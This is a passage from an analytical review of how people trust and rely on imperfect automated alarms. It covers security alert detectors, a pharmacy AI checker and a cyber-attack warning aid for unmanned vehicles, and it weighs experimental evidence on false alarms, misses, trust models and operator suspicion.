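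Which error is worse for performance probably depends on how low precision falls, how hard it is to check, and how well the operator copes with several tasks. The comparison also leaves out the harm done by an attack that nobody catches. Security teams don't trade the two errors one for one, either. On the network with 20 attacks a day, raising the threshold to cut false alarms from 1,000 to 18 adds about six misses, so each additional miss avoids roughly 160 false alarms. An experiment that compares 32 of one error with 32 of the other can't settle whether that trade is worthwhile.

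### Are aids below 70% reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments (released as a report in 2005 and published in 2007) and estimated when an imperfect aid stops being useful. Chen and Terrence quote the review as placing the "cross-over point", below which an aid was worse than no aid, at a reliability of 0.70, meaning that the aid gets 70% of all cases right. The figure is approximate, and Wickens and Colcombe cite the same review for a value of about 0.75.

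In theory, an aid that beats guessing should never make decisions worse, because people can weigh its advice according to its accuracy. An aid that is right 65% of the time does harm only if people give its advice too much weight or lose time and attention to it. The cross-over point therefore depends on the people and the task as well as the aid.

Results from the two alarms in Illinois that were right 60% of the time give the estimate mixed support. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm did worse than unaided students, but those with the miss-prone alarm did not do significantly worse at spotting failures.

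Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, tested an aid far below the 70% line. Students decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with suggestions from an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. With two possible answers, the 50% aid was no better than guessing. It slowed people down in both experiments, compared with working alone, but did not significantly reduce their accuracy in the second, which had 36 students. People can apparently disregard a useless aid, but doing so takes time. Zhang and colleagues tested no accuracy levels between 50% and 82%, so their results can't show whether the line is at 70%.

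An aid above the line may also fail to help. In the experiment with blurred digits, the weaker cues were right about 81% of the time. After some practice, students had a d′ of 1.46 with these cues and 1.41 without them. They would have reached 1.93 by always following the cues.

The 70% figure has no clear meaning for a detector of rare attacks. When half of all cases are signals and an aid makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms, its accuracy, hit rate and precision are equal. On a network they differ widely. The detector in the million-event example has an accuracy of 99.9% and a precision of 1.8%. If the rule refers to accuracy, this detector passes easily, but so does one that never raises an alert. If the rule refers to precision, almost every security detector fails.

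A better test is to compare the detector with what the team would find without it. An analyst who opened 100 random events a day would find one of the attacks about every 500 days. If she opened 100 random alerts instead, she would find nearly two attacks a day. A detector whose alerts are 98% false can therefore help her find almost 900 times as many attacks, because analysts, unlike the students in the laboratory, cannot do their task unaided.

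### Why rare attacks hide misses

For students in Illinois using the miss-prone alarm, 32 of the 72 silent trials were misses, and the screen confirmed each miss within seconds. Analysts almost never get such feedback. Suppose the detector in the example gets worse and misses four of the 20 daily attacks instead of two.

| | 2 misses a day | 4 misses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
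| Negative predictive value | 99.9998% | 99.9996% |
| Precision | 1.77% | 1.57% |
| Average time to find one missed attack by checking 100 random silent events a day | about 14 years | about 7 years |

The system now misses twice as many attacks, but its negative predictive value has barely changed. In Gérard and Manzey's experiment, reliance fell when the share of silences that were misses rose from 2 in 100 to 7 in 100. Here that share rises from about 2 in a million to 4 in a million, which no analyst could notice from experience.

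The extra misses have a larger effect on precision, because each one removes a true alert from the screen. But two fewer true alerts among a thousand false ones are easy to overlook, and an analyst who noticed the drop could reasonably attribute it to fewer attacks that week.

Analysts would be right to leave random silent events alone in both cases. If a check costs $5 and a miss costs $250,000, as assumed earlier, checking one random silent event has an expected benefit of 50 cents when there are two misses a day and a dollar when there are four. Even if the detector missed all 20 attacks, the benefit would only equal the cost. Relying completely on silence is therefore sensible whether the detector is good or useless, so a team's reliance is no evidence that its detector works.

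Analysts can find missed attacks much sooner by choosing which silent events to check. If the scores follow the normal curves assumed earlier, about 1.7 of the two missed attacks score between 2.19 and 3.09, just below the threshold, along with about 13,400 harmless events. An analyst who checked 100 events a day from this band would find a missed attack about every 11 weeks instead of every 14 years, and each check would be worth about $32. This method won't find attacks that the detector scores as completely ordinary, or attacks it never scores, such as the VPN logins that the impossible-travel software leaves out. Test attacks can reveal some of these.

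Meyer's rule therefore predicts that reliance in a SOC will hardly change, because the negative predictive value hardly changes. If false alarms also reduce reliance, as the experiment with red and green cues suggests, then whether analysts rely on silence may depend mostly on the false alarms they see every day. This matters most for operators who can check another source. A guard who stops trusting the motion alarm can watch the camera feed instead, but an analyst can't read a million records.

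### The Antioch High School shooting

Some misses are impossible to overlook. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student and then himself. The school district searched camera footage for guns using software from Omnilert, whose system raised the false alarm at Kenwood nine months later. The software did not detect the shooter's gun. District officials attributed the miss to where the shooter and his gun were in relation to the cameras, and Omnilert said the gun was not visible to the cameras.

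This was a miss. If the company is right that no camera had a view of the gun, a lower threshold would not have helped, since there was no image to score. Another camera or a person in the room might have helped.

A single miss of this kind should substantially lower an operator's estimate of the hit rate but barely reduce her confidence that silence means there is no gun. Real guns in schools are rare, so each one provides much of the available evidence about how often the software detects them. Someone who considered every hit rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would lower their average estimate from 50% to 33% after one miss. But on nearly all days there is no gun to detect, so the software's silence is still almost always correct. A guard who watched the cameras more closely after Antioch would be responding sensibly to the lower estimate of the hit rate, although she would probably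 never see a gun that the software had missed.

Even the hit rate is hard to estimate from such cases. The public hears about a miss when someone fires the gun. If a student carries a gun in a bag all day without triggering an alert and then takes it home, nobody records the miss.

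## How trust changes with each outcome and with what operators are told

The guard in the Antioch example holds two beliefs about the software, one about its hit rate and one about what it means when the software raises no alert. A trust rating combines both into one number. Most researchers collect that number only once, at the end of an experiment, so they can't tell which outcomes raised or lowered it. A few have asked for it after every decision.

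### Trust after each success and failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people 150 pictures and then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen. For each pair, people chose a picture, saw which one an automated aid suggested, and made a final choice. The screen then showed whether the final choice was right, which also revealed whether the aid had been right. People then marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

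| First choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Average change in trust, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong suggestion lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. Trust fell most when people gave up a right answer to follow the aid's wrong one. It fell less when they kept their right answer, although the aid had made the same mistake. Right suggestions raised trust most when they corrected a person's error.

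Earlier experiments found the same imbalance with very few failures. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump failed twice. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply at each fault. Yang and colleagues found that failures still affected trust more than successes did when as many as 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong.

Much of this effect, which researchers call a negativity bias, would appear even in someone with no bias. Suppose a person tracks only the share of suggestions that were right, and so far 15 out of 20 were, or 75%. One more success raises the share by 1.2 points, to 16 out of 21, while one more failure lowers it by 3.6 points, to 15 out of 21. A failure always changes the share more than a success does when more than half of the suggestions so far were right.

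The level at which trust settles is a better test of bias. After the last pair, average trust was 57 with the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. If trust had simply matched the percentage of right suggestions, it would have ended near 70, 80 and 90. Failures seem to have counted for more than successes, but by less than the three-to-one ratio of the changes suggests. This comparison assumes that people used the trust scale to rate the percentage of right suggestions, though nobody had asked them to.

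### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model of trust on such a tally. It keeps two counts, α for successes and β for failures, and predicts:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The name comes from the Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on α and β. The formula gives the distribution's average, and the curve narrows as α and β grow.

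If both counts start at 1, trust begins at 0.5. With illustrative weights of 1 for a success and 3 for a failure, nine successes raise trust to 10/11, or 0.91. One failure then adds 3 to β and lowers trust to 10/14, or 0.71, although the system has been right 90% of the time. Returning to 0.91 would take 30 successes in a row.

If the system continues to be right in a share r of cases, trust settles at:

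r·w_s / [r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f]

In the example, this is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, compared with 0.90 if successes and failures had equal weights. The final ratings in the picture experiment fit the formula if a failure weighed between about 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. This estimate is rough because trust may not have settled after 40 pairs.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while a detector flagged possible threats in the drones' pictures. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers fitted the starting counts and weights to each person, using the first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and the pattern among the other participants. The weight for failures was usually larger. The model's predictions were off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 for two older models.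 The comparison may be a little unfair to the older models, because the researchers adapted them to use only the detector's record, and one normally also uses the operator's behaviour.

The model doesn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang describe three types of people: those whose trust follows the detector's record and settles, "oscillators" whose ratings swing widely, and "disbelievers" whose trust is always low. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout. Improving a detector's precision is unlikely to change such people's ratings quickly.

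Because the counts only grow, each new outcome affects trust less than the one before. In the example, after 900 successes and 100 failures, another failure lowers trust by only 0.002. That is reasonable if the detector never changes, as the model assumes. But if attackers found a way around it and it became right only half the time, predicted trust would still be 0.68 after another 100 cases, although it would eventually settle at 0.25. It is unclear whether experienced analysts are this slow to notice, since the drone experiment lasted about an hour.

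The model also treats hits and correct rejections as the same kind of success, and misses and false alarms as the same kind of failure. When attacks are rare, the predicted trust therefore depends heavily on which outcomes the operator counts. On the network with a million events a day, an analyst who could count them all would reach a trust of 0.997 under the illustrative weights. If she counted only the alerts on her screen, 18 true and 1,000 false, her trust would settle at 0.006.

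### Whether false alarms or misses cost more trust

The picture experiment can't separate the effects of false alarms and misses, because pointing to the wrong picture is neither. In Kim and colleagues' study of pharmacists, the AI made both errors, flagging some correctly filled bottles and approving some wrongly filled ones. Trust fell more after misses, by about half a standard deviation. One pharmacist said, "I didn't lose as much trust when AI rejected the correct drug."

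The evidence for this result is limited. The difference between misses and false alarms was large among the half of the 30 pharmacists who also saw a graph of the AI's uncertainty, but tiny and not significant among the rest. Each pharmacist encountered only two misses, and the researchers fixed the sequence of bottles in advance, so the comparison depends heavily on reactions to two particular bottles.

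The opposite view is that false alarms damage trust more than misses do because people notice them more. The evidence for this is mostly about behaviour, which is a poor measure of trust. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* offers more direct evidence, as it linked trust to the effect of false alarms but probably not to the effect of misses.

Two experiments that traded misses against false alarms found no difference in trust ratings. One was Chen and Terrence's tank simulation. The other was *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), in which seventy students looked for mines in sonar images of the sea floor, half of which contained one. A detector drew a box around anything it classified as a mine, and each student used it at two thresholds.

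| Setting | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 | 11 | 6 | 44 | 87% |
| More false alarms | 45 | 5 | 12 | 38 | 79% |

The detector was right 83% of the time at both settings. The students' average trust did not differ significantly between the settings, although the detector made twice as many false alarms at one as at the other. That difference in false alarms was small by security standards, and nobody in the experiment used a detector whose alerts were mostly false.

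A false alarm doesn't always lower trust. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), trust fell within ten seconds after 17 of 76 early false alarms and rose after 11. After 75 late false alarms, it fell 21 times and rose 17 times. Some people may take a false alarm as a sign that the system is monitoring its surroundings, or something else in those ten seconds may have changed their trust.

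If visibility explains the disagreement, misses should reduce trust only slightly when people don't see them. An experiment by Zuniga and colleagues fits this idea. Sixty students earned points by following a moving drill with the mouse, and a chime was meant to sound when a cart in a hidden window was ready to send off. The four versions of the chime had the same d′ but sounded for between 67% and 91% of the ready carts. Nothing on the screen revealed a miss, and students whose chime missed more carts didn't check the window more often without being prompted by the chime. People can hardly lose trust over errors they never find out about, though this result, too, is about behaviour and not trust ratings.

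Visibility can't explain the pharmacists' ratings, because the screen showed them the truth about every bottle. It also doesn't easily fit the sonar result. Students could see the box around a harmless rock, while a missed mine had no box, so more false alarms should have lowered trust. But the students were beginners and got no feedback during the test, so they may have taken many false alarms for mines. How obvious an error is probably matters too. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which people lost trust in an aid that failed on easy targets, even though it was perfect on the hard ones.

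The consequences of an error are a better-supported explanation. In the picture experiment, the same mistake by the aid lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led to a wrong answer and by 3.7 when it didn't. A false alarm makes a pharmacist check again, whereas a miss could send a patient home with the wrong medicine. In the drill experiment, a false alarm required only a quick look at the other window, and the students answered about 97% of chimes whichever version they had. But consequences can't be the full explanation, because they were the same for both groups of pharmacists and only the group with the graph reacted clearly more to misses. The graph made the AI look confident when it approved a wrong bottle. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident errors reduce trust more, which would account for the difference between the groups.

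Together, these studies don't suggest that either type of error always reduces trust more. An error affects trust only if operators notice it, and the loss then seems to grow with the harm the error does and the confidence the system displayed. Misses can do serious harm in a SOC, but analysts never learn of most of them. They do see false alarms, most of which do little harm. False alarms are also much more common. On the example network, even if analysts learned of every miss, each one would have to reduce trust 500 times as much as a false alarm for misses to have the same total effect.

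### Telling operators the false-alarm rate

Knocton and colleagues told half of their students which setting the detector was on and how often to expect false alarms. These students trusted the detector more than the others did, and the benefit did not vary significantly with the false-alarm rate. The results don't show that false alarms reduced trust among the students who had not been told, although Knocton and colleagues write in their conclusion that they did.

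Disclosure did change how readily the students reported a mine. Those who had been told nothing reported mines more readily when the detector's threshold was lower, as if mines had become more common. The informed students kept their own threshold for reporting a mine roughly the same at both detector settings. Neither group became significantly better at telling mines from rocks. With the lower detector threshold, students did slightly worse than in a practised block without the detector, whether that block came before or after.

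The script that the researchers read out confused two ways of measuring false alarms, a mistake also found in security papers. It told students to expect a false alarm on 12% or 24% of "the trials", but those were shares of the images without a mine. False alarms occurred on 6% or 12% of all images. A student who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were, and perhaps trusted the detector more because it seemed to do better than promised. The experiment can't rule this out, although without feedback the students would have found it hard to count the false alarms.

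The choice of figure matters far more for a detector of rare attacks. The detector on the example network flags only one in 1,000 harmless events, yet 98% of its alerts are false. An analyst who hears only the first figure may expect most alerts to be real and soon be disappointed. Knocton and colleagues propose telling operators the precision of such systems. That seems right for setting expectations about alerts, but analysts should also hear the hit rate, since they could conclude from low precision alone that the detector is useless.

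### Showing the AI's uncertainty

Unlike overall error rates, the graph in the pharmacists' study gave information about each individual case. The AI examined each picture of a bottle 50 times, with random parts of its network switched off, and the graph showed the 50 probabilities it produced. A narrow green bar meant the runs agreed, and a spread of colours meant they didn't.

By the end, pharmacists with the graph trusted the AI more than those without it, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.04 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.07 in the usual two-sided test. Average trust over the whole session did not differ significantly (77 with the graph and 70 without it).

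The graph had a clearer effect on changes in trust. With the graph, trust rose more when the AI correctly approved a bottle and fell more when it approved a wrong one. When the AI correctly flagged a wrong bottle, trust rose without the graph but fell with it. This is probably because 16 of the 22 graphs for those hits showed a spread of colours, which made the AI's correct predictions appear uncertain to the pharmacists. Operators could lose trust in a security detector for the same reason, because many real attacks score only just above the threshold.

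Kim and colleagues did not analyse whether the graph made the pharmacists more accurate or faster. One pharmacist said the colours slowed them down, which might be the right response to a doubtful bottle. A rise in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the AI too little before.

In security, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose tying the displayed confidence to the cost of each decision. The software would first calibrate its scores, so that about 30% of the alerts marked "30%" really are attacks. It would then recommend escalating an alert when its probability of being an attack is at least:

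cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This is the earlier rule for acting on alerts, applied to each alert's probability instead of the detector's average precision. Chowdhury and Tanvir weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, so the software would recommend escalating an alert when its probability is at least 1/11, or 9.1%. They compared this rule with two others on a public set of network records, using two standard classifiers.

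| Rule for escalating | Attacks closed, logistic regression | Harmless records escalated, logistic regression | Attacks closed, random forest | Harmless records escalated, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of 0.5 or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score of 0.7 or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated probability of 9.1% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

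No analyst took part in this comparison. The second row represents people who see uncalibrated confidence, on the assumption that they would act only when it is high. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners, at times as if they had already recruited the participants, but they leave it for future work because they lacked resources and ethical approval.

The fall in missed attacks is therefore mainly what a much lower threshold would produce, and it is not evidence that a better display changes anyone's trust. The harm from "misaligned" confidence also appears with only one of the classifiers. With the random forest, the 0.7 rule had a slightly lower total cost than the 0.5 rule. The proposed safeguard, which escalates highly uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold, could never have taken effect because it applies to probabilities between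 45% and 55%, far above the 9.1% threshold.

The idea is still worth testing on people, though choosing the cost ratio would be the hard part. On the example network, a ratio of ten to one would mean about eight misses a day. At the earlier ratio of 50,000 to one, the software would recommend escalating anything with a probability above 0.002%. An analyst might well lose faith in a tool that displayed a 0.01% chance of an attack and recommended investigating. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* put people in simulated SOCs with an AI triage tool. It reports that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could lead them to rely on the tool too much or remain sceptical of it.

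### Trust without the truth

The Beta model requires each outcome to be classed as a success or a failure, and Guo and Yang assume that the operator learns which it was immediately. Security analysts seldom find out at all, so an analyst's count of successes and failures reflects her own verdicts, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose an analyst correctly judges 80% of true alerts and 80% of false ones (an invented figure). The table shows the share of alerts she would believe are true. In the last column, investigators tell her about every false alert she escalates, but nobody reopens the alerts she closes.

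| Real precision | Apparent precision without feedback | Apparent precision with feedback on escalated alerts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 21% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 74% | 72% |

Without feedback, an analyst thinks a very imprecise detector is more than ten times as precise as it is, and she underestimates a precise one. If the team raised the detector's precision from 1.8% to 90%, a fiftyfold improvement, her estimate would rise less than fourfold. If she gets feedback only on the alerts she escalates, she always underestimates the detector's precision, because she still counts the true alerts she wrongly closed as false alarms.

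When outcomes are missing, other factors can change operators' trust. Smith and colleagues had 36 military personnel search sonar images with the help of a detector over more than 24 hours without sleep. The longer the participants had been awake, the less they trusted the detector, although its behaviour never changed. Tiredness may have been the cause, but by then they had also been exposed to its errors for longer. Colleagues' opinions probably matter as well. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of several people and robots, predicted people's trust ratings better than a model that used only their direct experience.

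A SOC can supply some of the missing outcomes by having a second analyst reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts and report the results to the whole team. At a precision of 1.8%, about one in 220 of the alerts that the analyst in the table closes would be a real attack, so a sample of 100 would usually contain none. She would need a sample of several hundred to learn much about the attacks she had dismissed.

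## When alerts make operators suspect an attack

Reinvestigating closed alerts helps analysts judge how far to trust their detector. Judging whether someone is attacking right now is a separate task, and an operator can suspect an attack with or without an alert. In the main experiment on this kind of suspicion, Air Force officers were in charge of an unmanned ground vehicle.

### Three parts of suspicion

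Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, describe suspicion as a temporary state in which uncertainty, mental activity and a perception of malicious intent occur together. Suppose an unmanned vehicle turns left where its route goes straight on. Its operator is uncertain when she doesn't know why it turned. She is mentally active when she works through explanations, such as a worn wheel, a bad map or an intruder. She perceives malicious intent when she thinks somebody may have caused the turn on purpose.

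The operator is suspicious only when all three are present. If she doesn't consider malicious intent, she is just troubleshooting a fault. If she is already sure there is an attack, she only has to decide how to respond.

Suspicion is different from low trust. Bobko and colleagues observed that researchers had studied trust and distrust in automation extensively but had paid little attention to suspicion. Suppose the vehicle has a separate aid that warns of cyber-attacks, and the aid reports that somebody has changed the route. An operator's trust in the aid will lead her to suspect tampering, while an operator who distrusts it may ignore the warning and keep driving. Low trust can also occur without suspicion, as when a sensor fails whenever it rains and nobody suspects sabotage.

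Lyons (2015), in a presentation on Air Force research, calls trust, distrust and suspicion "orthogonal", meaning they vary independently. That is probably too strong, at least for people's general tendencies, because Strang (2020), in *Recognizing Potential Cyberspace Warriors through the Use of Suspicion Propensity Index*, found a significant correlation between a trust questionnaire and one that measures how readily people become suspicious.

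In *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation*, Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017) describe a 20-item questionnaire that measures suspicion as a temporary state, and several experiments that used versions of it. In preliminary results from 370 people, suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. The researcher had expected the fall because suspicion takes mental effort. In another experiment, participants watched videos of students explaining their test scores, without knowing which students had cheated. Participants were more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, particularly if the group included a planted member who voiced suspicion.

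### Eight missions with Sentinel

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) ran eight simulated missions with 32 Air Force officers. An aid called Sentinel was supposed to alert the officer to cyber-attacks on the vehicle, but it sometimes missed an attack or raised a false alarm.

| | Sentinel raises an alert | Sentinel stays silent |
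|---|---|---|
| **Attack present** | **Hit:** suspicion rose | **Miss:** suspicion rose, and officers looked for more information and took longer to respond; 17.2% of responses were less desirable and 21.9% showed over-reliance |
| **No attack present** | **False alarm:** the alert alone did not raise suspicion; 95.3% of responses were highly desirable | **Correct rejection:** the natural baseline for the other three |

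The percentages correspond to 11, 14 and 61 responses out of 64. If every officer responded in every mission, each faced two misses and two false alarms, because no whole number of responses out of 32 or 96 gives 17.2%. The other four missions were probably two hits and two correct rejections.

A warning about an attack didn't make officers suspect one. Gay explains in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, a dissertation from the same project, that an alert can prompt operators to search more widely for information, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. After a false alarm, there was no attack to find. This fits the chemical-plant experiments in Berlin, where the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once students could check the alarms. A rating taken after the search would also miss any suspicion the officer had felt briefly and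 then dismissed.

Another possible explanation is that the officers sensed that Sentinel was unreliable. If the eight missions were divided equally among the four outcomes, its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 50%, so its d′ was zero. Its alerts would then have carried no information about whether there was an attack, and a rational officer who knew this would have ignored them. However, two missions of each kind are hardly enough to learn this from experience.

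Dividing missions this way lets experimenters separate the effect of an alert from the effect of an attack. But any useful detector raises alerts more often when there is an attack. If operators know that a detector is usually right, an alert alone might well make them suspicious.

### What the officers noticed without an alert

When Sentinel missed an attack, it gave no alert, just as on a mission with no attack. The officers still grew more suspicious, so the attack must have had some effect they could notice, presumably in the vehicle's behaviour or on their screens. Calhoun and colleagues list cues that another experiment used to make people searching the web suspicious, including a flashing screen, slow pages and websites written in stilted English, all of which people can notice without a detector.

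Such cues are harder to interpret than an alert, which probably explains why the officers responded more slowly and disagreed more about what to do. The 14 responses that showed over-reliance presumably came from officers who took the lack of an alert from Sentinel as a sign that nothing was wrong. If none of these 14 were among the 11 less desirable responses, the officers responded poorly to 25 of 64 misses, compared with at most 3 of 64 false alarms.

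Stutts (2020), in *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, also found slow responses to attacks. People operating simulated drones took significantly longer to respond to cyber events, whether they were aviators, gamers or neither, and their workload affected how accurately they responded.

Still, the officers could catch attacks that the detector missed, which an analyst who sees only alerts can't do. If the other 39 responses all dealt with the attack successfully, the officers made up for 61% of Sentinel's misses. With a detector that caught 90% of attacks, the same recovery rate would raise the combined hit rate of detector and operator to about 96%.

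### Does suspicion make decisions worse?

Gay and colleagues found that greater suspicion was associated with worse performance by the officer and Sentinel as a team, in both the quality and the speed of the response. The earlier *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017) also reported that suspicion correlated negatively with response quality.

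These correlations don't show that suspicion harms decisions. A missed attack makes officers suspicious and is also hard to deal with, so suspicion and poor decisions would occur together even if suspicion improved decisions. The table below illustrates this with an invented split between suspicious and unsuspicious officers. Its row totals match the experiment if the 25 poor responses to misses were separate cases.

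| | Good responses when suspicious | Good responses when not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 34 of 48 (71%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 39 of 64 |
| False alarms | 8 of 8 (100%) | 53 of 56 (95%) | 61 of 64 |
| Both | 42 of 56 (75%) | 58 of 72 (81%) | 100 of 128 |

In this example, suspicious officers do better after misses and after false alarms but worse overall, because officers mostly become suspicious in the harder missions. A better test would compare officers within the same mission, or make randomly chosen officers more suspicious, for instance by telling them beforehand about a recent attack.

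The findings on suspicion and speed also seem inconsistent. Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which, taken literally, means that more suspicious officers responded faster. But the 2019 article says that officers grew more suspicious after misses and took longer to respond.

In the dissertation, "response time" may mean a score that is higher when the response is faster. That would also explain the reported direct relationship between response time and performance, which would otherwise suggest that slower teams did better. Or both statements could be literally true, if misses slowed everyone down but the more suspicious officers were quicker within each mission. The article's description of what happened after misses is safer to rely on because its meaning is clear.

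Strang's results make suspicion look more like an asset. She gave questionnaires to Air Force cyber operators, who averaged 22.8 years in the field, and to airmen with no cyber experience. In both groups, a general tendency to be suspicious correlated with scores on a questionnaire about cyber missions. The cyber operators were more suspicious overall, and length of service had a stronger effect on their suspicion than on that of the other airmen.

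Strang suggests that cyber operators become more suspicious over time. But she surveyed people with different lengths of service instead of following the same people for years, and she describes very high drop-out rates, so the difference may arise because less suspicious people left. Her study also measured a lasting tendency, while Gay and colleagues studied suspicion during particular missions. A person who is usually quick to suspect an attack might handle attacks well and still be slower on the missions that make her most suspicious.

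### Outside the simulation

Two false alarms per officer are too few to produce a cry-wolf effect, so the 95.3% describes how people respond when false alarms are still new to them. The figure may be much lower for operators who have seen hundreds.

The officers also came from a single service. Gay and colleagues note that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems, which could make them slower to suspect an attack and more likely to over-rely on Sentinel. SOC analysts, whose job is to look for intruders, may respond differently.

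Attacks were also far more common in the simulation than they would be in the field, where the base rate is so low that alerts and odd vehicle behaviour usually have innocent causes. Officers who learned from the simulation to suspect an attack whenever the vehicle misbehaved would therefore usually be wrong on real missions.

### The follow-up with drone pilots

*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned follow-up in which pilots would use small drones to look for injured troops. Malicious software might change a drone's route and falsify the pilot's display to hide the change. Sentinel would look for inconsistencies in the control data and offer ways to recover, some with estimates of how long they would take and how well they would work. The pilot could restore the original route, fly the drone manually,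 land it, call in another one, or ignore Sentinel and carry on.

The plan had twelve scenarios, three for each outcome in the two-by-two table, so Sentinel would again be no better than chance. The scenarios also varied eight other things, including battery power, the number of drones and whether the pilot received a history of earlier attacks. This design can screen many possible influences efficiently, but it is poorly suited to confirming that an alert and an attack together have a special effect. For example, pilots would receive the history in four of the six scenarios where Sentinel was right, but in only two of the six where it was wrong. A difference in suspicion between those two sets of scenarios could come from the history rather than from whether Sentinel was right.

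SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report summary from a research centre funded by the US Defense Department, describes the experiment with pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology. After each mission, the pilots recorded the response they had chosen, their reasoning and their confidence in that response. The summary gives the project's aims and hypotheses but no figures on suspicion, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the ground-vehicle results.

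The falsified display would make this a much harder test than a visible fault. If the screen shows the drone on course and Sentinel gives no alert, the pilot may have no reason to suspect an attack. The earlier officers could make up for Sentinel's misses only because they had evidence that the attacker had failed to hide.

SERC expects simulation training to help pilots maintain an appropriate level of suspicion throughout a mission, even without an alert. Alshammari (2019), in *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, also concluded from an experiment and interviews that Air Force operators need training to detect and respond to attacks. Training may help pilots recognise the signs of an attack, but I doubt they can stay alert to one for a whole shift, given the preliminary finding that suspicion fades. A routine check against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as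 an independent position signal, would not require the pilot to be suspicious already.

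## How accurately people judge security alerts

Most SOC analysts have to decide on every alert in the queue, whether or not they feel suspicious. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested whether a high share of false alarms makes people judge impossible-travel alerts less accurately.

### Fifty alerts, half or mostly false

The 52 participants, most of them students at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, acted as junior analysts. After five practice alerts, each of them judged 50 more without knowing how reliable the detector was. They had a playbook that explained how to weigh locations, travel times and types of internet provider. Two extra alerts told participants which answer to choose, and the researchers dropped one person who got one of these wrong.

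| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alerts | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Share of true alerts escalated (hit rate) | median 83%, mean 78% | median 86%, mean 69% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were true (precision) | median 80%, mean 80% | median 33%, mean 42% |
| Share of all decisions that were correct | mean 75% | mean 76% |
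| Time for the whole task | median 13.4 minutes | median 18.8 minutes |

The groups differed significantly in precision and time but not in hit rate. They were equally confident in their decisions and reported similar workloads. The researchers concluded that analysts become less precise as the false-alarm share rises, and that a detector with a 50% false-alarm share "would yield significant improvements in analyst accuracy". They suggested that the first group had learned from its many true alerts which alerts it could safely close, or that the second group had escalated doubtful alerts to be safe.

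### What the base rate explains

The change in base rate would have lowered precision even if both groups had judged alerts equally well, so neither explanation is needed to account for the drop. The first group escalated 78% of its true alerts. Its overall accuracy of 75% implies that it also escalated about 28% of its false ones, though its average precision of 80% suggests about 20%. The first two rows of the table below apply these rates to the second group's alerts, and the last row uses the second group's own averages to estimate what it did.

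| | True alerts escalated, of 7 | False alerts escalated, of 43 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's rates, 20% of false alerts escalated | 5.5 | 8.6 | 39% |
| First group's rates, 28% of false alerts escalated | 5.5 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Second group | 4.8 | 9.8 | 33% |

The second group's average precision (42%) is higher than the 33% in the last row because it is an average of individual scores, and at least one very selective person scored 100%.

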